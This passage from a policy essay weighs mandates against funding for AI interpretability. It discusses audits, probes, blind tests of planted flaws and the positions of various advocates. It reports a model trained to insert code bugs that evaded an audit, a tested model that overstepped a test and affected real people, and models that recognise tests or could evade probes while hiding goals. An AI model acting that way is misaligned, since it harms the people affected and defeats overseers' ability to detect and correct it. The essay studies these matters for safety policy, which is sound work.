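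The most recent exercise that Anthropic described in April was harder. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit never created those conditions and missed the flaw. Anthropic's monitoring of deployed models detected the bad behaviour, and its checks on training data flagged the data that caused it. A safety case that combined all three would have been stronger than the audit alone.

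Outsiders at AISI found the next problem, and in August they published the results of a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

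In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, raised the rating to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's interpretability tools had already detected a similar tendency in Mythos 5, which could take reckless actions while representing them as off-limits, but they had not shown how often the model would act this way in AISI's test.

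### What voluntary work means for policy

Anthropic read its models' activations without a legal requirement or government funding to do so. This is the baseline for judging both policies. A mandate to run probes before release would change little at Anthropic, though it could matter at a developer that does less, or if Anthropic lost interest. A grant to develop another tool for reading activations might pay for work that the company would do anyway.

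Much of the evidence that these tools are weak also comes from Anthropic. Researchers in its fellowship programme led both *AuditBench* and the study of natural behaviour, and the company published its own failed audit. A developer that expected a regulator to punish poor results might not have published it. A disclosure rule should therefore require developers to report failed audits without penalising them for the failures.

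### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Amodei's goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic has made progress toward this. In April it described the interpretability work on its recent models as limited, but two months later it was running probes on every transcript for most of post-training. Natural-language autoencoders, which it introduced in 2026, also let an AI agent search activations without first knowing which features matter.

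But as of December 2026, the published evidence does not show that Anthropic has reached the goal. In *AuditBench*, the average white-box tool raised success to only 46.9% on the easiest models. The best tool, which did not use interpretability, found 58% of the flaws overall. Both figures come from tests with open models and a weak agent, so Anthropic's own researchers may do better on Claude.

The goal is also hard to test, because calculating the share of a frontier model's problems that the tools find would require a complete list of those problems, which nobody has. Anthropic could reasonably claim success if its tools found most planted flaws of many kinds, with few false alarms, and predicted problems that were later discovered during use. It has not published such results.

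### The four tests applied

Anthropic's combination of probes, natural-language autoencoders and interventions is probably the best method in use. It comes closest to passing the first test, faithfulness. The autoencoders' descriptions are not faithful enough on their own, since they can be fabricated, but the grader-awareness experiment showed that researchers can check a description by changing the activations and measuring the effect. They have done this for only a few findings.

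The tools' coverage is worse. Researchers ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, but only for problems that somebody had listed. The natural-language autoencoder can find unlisted problems, but researchers measuring grader awareness applied it to only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each transcript. Neither tool can find a goal that never becomes active in the transcripts, as the example of the model with the memory file showed.

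The method's error rate for detecting hidden goals is unknown. *AuditBench* reports miss rates for related tools on other companies' models, but these rates vary so much with how the models were trained that a single average would be misleading.

It is also unclear whether the method will carry over to new models. Researchers trained new probes for Mythos 5, and a good result for last year's probes is weak evidence that this year's work. To avoid teaching its models to evade the probes, Anthropic sensibly never used probe scores as a reward in training. But it sometimes fixed training problems that the probes had revealed, so some pressure to evade them may remain.

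### What a law could specify now

The most useful thing a law could require now is a blind test of each developer's audits. An outside body would plant flaws in some copies of the developer's model and give others harmless training. The audit team would examine all the copies without knowing which were flawed. The developer would then publish how many flaws the team missed and how many clean copies it wrongly flagged as flawed, with separate figures for each method of planting flaws. The test should include audits with and without interpretability tools, to show what the tools add.

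To be 95% confident that an audit misses no more than 20% of such flaws, the outside body would need 14 flawed copies, and the team would have to find the flaw in every one. The 20% limit is far less demanding than the 5% limit suggested for a purchase commitment, but 14 out of 14 would be more informative than three out of three. The copies would have to be new and secret, since anyone can practise on the *AuditBench* models.

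A law could also require developers to monitor training for a list of named behaviours, keep the records, and never reward a model for a low probe score. An inspector could check compliance from the developer's files. Another reasonable requirement would be to repeat important safety tests with the model's test awareness suppressed and publish both sets of results. This would answer part of cheema's complaint, although a regulator could not yet say how large a difference between the two sets should block a release.

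A law should not name a particular tool. Grosse's 2024 sketch of a safety case depended on dictionary features like those sparse autoencoders find. If a legislature had required such features that year, developers would have had to keep using a method that a leading team largely abandoned in 2025.

A law also could not yet require developers to prove with interpretability that a model has no hidden goal. No published method comes close to proving this, so a regulator would have to refuse every frontier model or accept very weak evidence. Amodei's doubts about compulsory "brain scans" are justified for such a requirement. A pass mark on the blind test would have a similar problem for now, because nobody knows how well results on planted flaws predict results on natural ones. A regulator should set a pass mark only if audits that do well on planted flaws are also found to catch the problems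 that models later show in use.

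## Who favours requiring, who favours funding, and why they disagree

Several prominent advocates share Amodei's doubt that governments should require interpretability yet, but they disagree about what to do until the tools improve. Some want public money for research, and others want disclosure, outside testing or a duty to explain. A few think safety policy should depend less on interpretability.

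### Research before rules

The Federation of American Scientists memorandum puts research first and leaves any ranking of AI systems until later. A White House council would name interpretability a priority in the national plan for AI research, and the budget office would tell agencies to plan their spending accordingly. DARPA and NSF would then ask Congress for the money. Agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to try to fix the weaknesses security testers found in models.

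Once researchers could rank systems by how well people understand them, agencies would favour the better-understood ones when buying. The memorandum suggests counting poor understanding as part of a system's cost. Suppose one system costs $10 million and a better-understood competitor $11 million. If an agency put the cost of possible hidden weaknesses at $2 million for the first and $0.5 million for the second, it would buy the second. This would reward interpretability without legally requiring it, but only among companies that want government customers, and a flawed ranking method would reward the wrong work.

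The memorandum's main argument is that people will not adopt AI they cannot trust, so interpretability would help the United States keep its lead. This argument may appeal to officials who dislike regulation, but it could steer money towards research that makes models easier to sell, which may not help a regulator.

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues also appealed to national competition. They observed that researchers studying how models reason had concentrated on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its reasoning models. They asked the US government for computing power reserved for interpretability, steady funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric, and a NIST working group on standards for access.

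Their standard would extend the Fabric's approach from open models to private ones. A company would keep control of its weights, and could monitor outside researchers' work and limit how much they downloaded. This would solve the technical part of the access problem, but the recommendations include no legal duty to adopt it, so a developer could still refuse.

Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, based his case on market failure. He told Congress that private companies naturally spend more time on commercial applications than on a general understanding of how models make decisions. He suggested an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, though he called the analogy imperfect. Biologists knew roughly how much DNA they had to read, but nobody knows how many features or circuits a frontier model contains, so a similar effort might not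 produce as complete a map.

The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) likewise criticises companies for favouring "shiny products" over explaining how those products work. It recommends giving academics more computing power through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot run by the NSF. The pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $50 million in support, mostly computing, from Microsoft and Nvidia. But it also covers health and the environment, so these sums do not measure support for interpretability. Extra computing power also does not give researchers access to private models.

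### Amodei's move from disclosure to compulsory testing

In April 2025, Amodei opposed making "brain scans" compulsory, "at least at this stage". He preferred disclosure, which would let companies learn from one another and show the public which were behaving more responsibly.

By June 2026 Amodei had decided that disclosure was no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks and he thought biological risks might soon follow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that laws written earlier, before the risks were clear, might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this in its own voluntary policies, where a fixed list of requirements could easily lead the company to put 95% of its compliance effort into things that matter very little. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this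 problem.

He now wants qualified third parties to test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Interpretability isn't on the list because the list covers risks and leaves the testing methods open, so the proposal is consistent with his earlier objection to compulsory "brain scans".

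The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay does not mention interpretability either. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the models, question the developer, and publish a review of the report's main claims.

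These duties could still create demand for interpretability, since an evaluator assessing loss of control might want to know whether a model has a hidden goal. The strength of that demand depends on whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the regulator must show a violation. Suppose an evaluator finds no hidden goal but estimates that its methods would miss half of such goals. A regulator that required a safety case could refuse permission until the developer produced better evidence. Under one of the enforcement options in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. That agency might have to allow the release unless the evaluator treated the uncertainty itself as a significant risk.

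The framework also provides for evaluators to have access to a developer's most capable models, but doesn't specify whether this includes weights and activations. An evaluator that could only send prompts would have little use for better interpretability tools.

### Proposals to require explanations

*Require AGI to be Explainable* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes requiring developers to explain an AGI's answers instead of pausing AI development. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. To explain an answer, a developer would change one thing at a time and check whether the answer changed. If a model had classified a small oak as a tree, for instance, the developer might alter the model's estimate of the oak's height. Specialised AI systems that people had carefully checked would help choose what to alter.

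The post also considers the harder case of asking a model whether it plans to take over the world. Small changes to the question would reveal little, because the answer probably depends on what the model believes. A developer might need to find the model's belief about whether it would succeed, change that belief and ask again. The author does not know whether this is feasible, and worries that a developer might falsely claim to have found the belief or that changing it might provoke a real attempt.

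Part of this idea now looks more practical, because Anthropic has suppressed a model's awareness that it is being tested in a similar way. But Anthropic could recognise test awareness in ordinary transcripts, whereas a belief about taking over the world might never become active in such transcripts.

The duty might improve safety even if the explanations were poor. Its author expects it to cost developers most when their systems use concepts unfamiliar to people, which would discourage them from building such systems. However, a broad law might block useful software, and a narrow one might be easy to evade. After considering these difficulties, the author gives the proposal only a "lukewarm endorsement" and thinks strong laws would become possible only after some alarming event.

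*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes relying more on private pressure. Auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers would use causal evidence from inside models, and developers would design their models to provide it. If an insurer charged $5 million a year less for a model with such evidence, the developer would save money as long as producing the evidence cost less than that.

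An insurer would offer this discount only if the evidence predicted smaller losses. It might learn this for common failures by comparing claims over several years, but catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. The policy would also cap its payout, so it would have little reason to care about harm beyond the cap. Private pressure is therefore more likely to improve evidence about everyday faults than about hidden goals.

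### The case for judging each use of a model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that interpretability provides useful evidence but objects to making it the test for deployment. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how each surgeon's mind works, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, liability, and the power to withdraw a licence.

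Under this approach, an institution would authorise each use of a model separately, and only if six conditions were met:

- most real use falls within the approved purpose
- somebody can check the outputs
- the organisation using the model monitors it after release
- a named party is responsible
- people affected can obtain reasons and appeal
- there is a procedure, with triggers set in advance, for withdrawing the model

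Each of the six conditions scores 1 or 0, and the lowest score decides whether a hospital can use a system for that purpose. A system that met only five would fail, so excellent interpretability evidence could not make up for the lack of an appeal process.

Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's outputs dealt with them. A developer might therefore find the right information inside a model but be unable to make the model act on it.

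Konrad and colleagues' approach suits credit, employment and medicine, where people can often see mistakes and withdraw the system. It is less reassuring for a frontier model with a hidden goal, which might behave well under monitoring until it could do irreversible harm. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker for such a model, because it may be able to tell when it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models can recognise tests, and recommend several independent kinds of evaluation. Interpretability could be one of them. Their approach is also far from standard practice. In one review, only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a forward-looking study of performance after release.

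### The case against mechanistic interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the research itself. They recommend spending less on the study of neurons and circuits, and planning on the assumption that it will not work out. They think researchers should study large patterns in a model before its smallest parts, just as forecasters predict the weather without following every molecule in the air.

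They also doubt that anyone can make a complete explanation short enough to use. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph a person can easily remember takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. A summary that short would probably omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to the field's record. In one test, saliency maps barely changed when researchers set parts of a model to random values, so the maps could not have shown what the model had learned. Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, but the parts they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

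Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. This method also examines and alters a model's internals, so it is a form of interpretability. Their objection should therefore affect which interpretability research a government funds, more than whether it funds any.

Later tests give them some support. Linear probes, which also read patterns across many neurons, have often outperformed sparse autoencoders. But Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest by altering their activations, and this made audits less successful.

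Some researchers reject the claim that complexity makes the search hopeless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls the worry about ever more complex explanations common and some replies to it persuasive. Even if usable explanations exist, researchers have to find them before a developer replaces the model.

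Another reply is that a safety claim may not need a complete explanation. A reviewer checking whether a model has a hidden goal needs a reliable answer, but doesn't need to know how the model writes poetry. The argument about terabytes is much weaker against a detector with one narrow purpose, though the detector would still have to work in unusual cases.

### Designs that combine rules and money

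Several proposals combine requirements with funding or research help. Anthropic's framework would pay evaluators from government money or a common industry fund, so that they didn't depend on the company they were reviewing. An agency could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient. If evaluators could spend some of this money on interpretability tools, the mandate would create both customers and funding for interpretability research.

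*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a broader set of measures. Agencies would fund research and hire experts who could assess the results, while CAISI would write a standard form for companies to disclose how well they understand their models. The government might also offer tax credits or purchasing preference to companies that could demonstrate such understanding. A standard form would make companies easier to compare, which would help produce the ranking that the Federation of American Scientists wants.

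The financial rewards would be harder to design well. The guide itself describes a feature that researchers had labelled "word starts with the letter S" because it responded to words such as "stream" and "send", but it often failed to respond to "short". A company could demonstrate such a feature convincingly and claim a tax credit, even though the label was partly wrong.

*Position* (2025) proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish a much smaller "analog" model, trained with the same data and objectives. Outside researchers could examine the analog freely, and the developer could apply their findings to the large model. This would let researchers work without depending on the developer for access, at little public cost.

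The paper surveys evidence that safety and interpretability methods transfer between models of different sizes. But a method can transfer even when a flaw does not. A large model might be able to hide a goal that a small one cannot, so finding nothing in the small model would be weak evidence about the large one. The proposal would therefore help researchers develop methods more than it would help a regulator judge a particular model.

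In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A law setting such a minimum would need a strict definition of safety research. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on safety. It would need to spend another $700 million on safety to reach a third, but only $200 million if it could count $500 million of existing work on making its products more reliable. Much of the new research might be safety work other than interpretability.

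A government could also fund research now and create a duty only when the tools pass a benchmark. Under California's car law of the 1960s, a similar duty took effect once the state had certified practical devices. This approach avoids requiring the impossible and ties the timing of the duty to evidence.

Triggering a duty when a developer passes a benchmark can also give developers a reason to fail it. If passing earned a developer $10 million but triggered a duty that would cost it $30 million, the developer would lose money by passing. An independent supplier would not face that cost and might gain customers from the new duty. The government would therefore need to fund outsiders and give them white-box access. Otherwise, developers could delay the duty by producing nothing.

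### Disagreement about time and the state of the science

In April 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years earlier. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it waiting for interpretability to improve. Waiting the full two years would still leave a gap of at least one year.

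The Federation of American Scientists memorandum cites much the same gap as a reason to fund research quickly, but the gap could equally be a reason to delay the most capable models. The choice depends on whether a government thinks money would speed up interpretability enough, and whether it could persuade other countries to wait. *Require AGI to be Explainable* predicted that if the US became eager to enforce an explanation law, the same arguments would probably persuade China.

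Someone who expects dangerous models within two years has reason to doubt both long research programmes and technology-forcing rules, since DARPA's first explainable AI programme and the 1970 car standards took much longer. Giving evaluators access and running blind tests of existing tools could help sooner. Training researchers and funding risky ideas would be more worthwhile if dangerous models were further off.

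Advocates also disagree about whether a law has to wait for the science. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that efforts to govern frontier AI rarely specify how understanding a model's internals would help, and attributes the uncertainty largely to unsolved technical problems. Watney would fund research so that governments can demand more. *Require AGI to be Explainable* argues for a mandate. Its author at first dismissed explanations as infeasible, but later called that objection too perfectionist because a rule can do some good even when firms comply imperfectly.

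Imperfect compliance is more acceptable for some duties than for others. If a developer only has to report how often its detector fails, the report is useful to the regulator even when the detector is poor. If the developer has to show that a model has no hidden goal, accepting poor evidence could lead the regulator to approve a dangerous model. Advocates who seem to disagree about how mature interpretability is may have different duties in mind.

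### Disagreement about whom to trust

The Center for AI Policy distrusts companies' incentives and would give more resources to universities. Anthropic accepts that "self-assessment is not enough", but would still have developers write the first assessment. Konrad and colleagues want independent checks because what a company reports about itself may be incomplete. Distrust of developers can therefore be a reason to fund outsiders or to require developers to give them access.

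It leads to a strict mandate only when combined with some trust in the regulator. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the opposite view. Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, compares the agency Amodei wants to the offices that license American drivers. He predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that this would put the US at a disadvantage against China. Kahn replies that many industries with safety rules remain competitive, and that the US could exempt models built for national security, though he thinks such an exemption would probably be a bad idea.

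Americans for Responsible Innovation has the opposite worry. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal would require a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. Anthropic's framework comes fairly close, because it would let an agency seek fines when a company deployed a model with inadequately controlled risks. But the framework lists that power as an option for legislators, not among the provisions Anthropic wants in every version of the law.

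### What governments are willing to pass

*Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026. The strictest bills failed to gain support, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Advocates who want some law soon therefore have a reason to propose disclosure requirements, even if a stricter mandate would produce more research. For the same reason, a law that passes may change little at the leading companies.

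Amodei's call for compulsory testing pushes this strategy to its limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Quartz contrasted them with an executive order that asks developers to give the government early access voluntarily. But that same month the government restricted Anthropic's most capable models, so officials were willing to act even without a law specifying what evidence they needed.

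The Center for AI Policy cites Pew Research Center polling that found rising concern about AI's effects. This gives advocates little guidance on which policy the public prefers, because a person worried about AI can support a grant, a ban or both.

Funding is politically easier than a strict mandate, but it is not guaranteed. The 2025 AI Action Plan supported the interpretability programme that became AI Forge, as several advocates had wanted. In *IAPS Researchers React*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one researcher welcomed this support and hoped for more work on problems that industry neglects. Another warned that budget and staff cuts across the government would force agencies to choose among their priorities. Advocates who compare an ideal grant programme with a realistic mandate, or the reverse, will be misled.

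### What the advocates stand to gain

Many of the people making these proposals know the subject because they work in it, and some would benefit if governments took their advice.

| Advocates | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Bau directs the computing service they want the government to fund. McGrath co-founded an interpretability start-up, and Schwettmann co-founded a non-profit laboratory with contracts to audit models. |
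| Amodei | Anthropic invests in interpretability start-ups and hoped to use its own research to win customers. |
| Sengupta and colleagues | They work for Lexsi Labs, a company laboratory, and recommend that auditors, insurers and buyers rely on interpretability. |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Their article promotes representation engineering and describes their side's own results with it. |

These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they do not make the arguments wrong. Bau and colleagues state their interests in the biographies in their submission. Inferring someone's position from their interests can also give the wrong answer. Anthropic has one of the leading interpretability teams, so it might have gained from a law that required "brain scans" in 2025, because competitors would have struggled to comply. Amodei opposed such a law. He may have been acting against his company's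 interest, or he may have wanted to avoid a duty that Anthropic could not meet either.

Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain size. The thresholds in the 2026 framework support his claim for start-ups.

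They do less for a company just above the line. If testing and reporting cost each developer $10 million a year, a company earning $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on them. Anthropic would spend about 0.015%, based on a report cited by Kahn that its revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year. A pooled fund that charged developers in proportion to revenue would reduce larger developers' advantage, and could also pay for evaluators' interpretability research.
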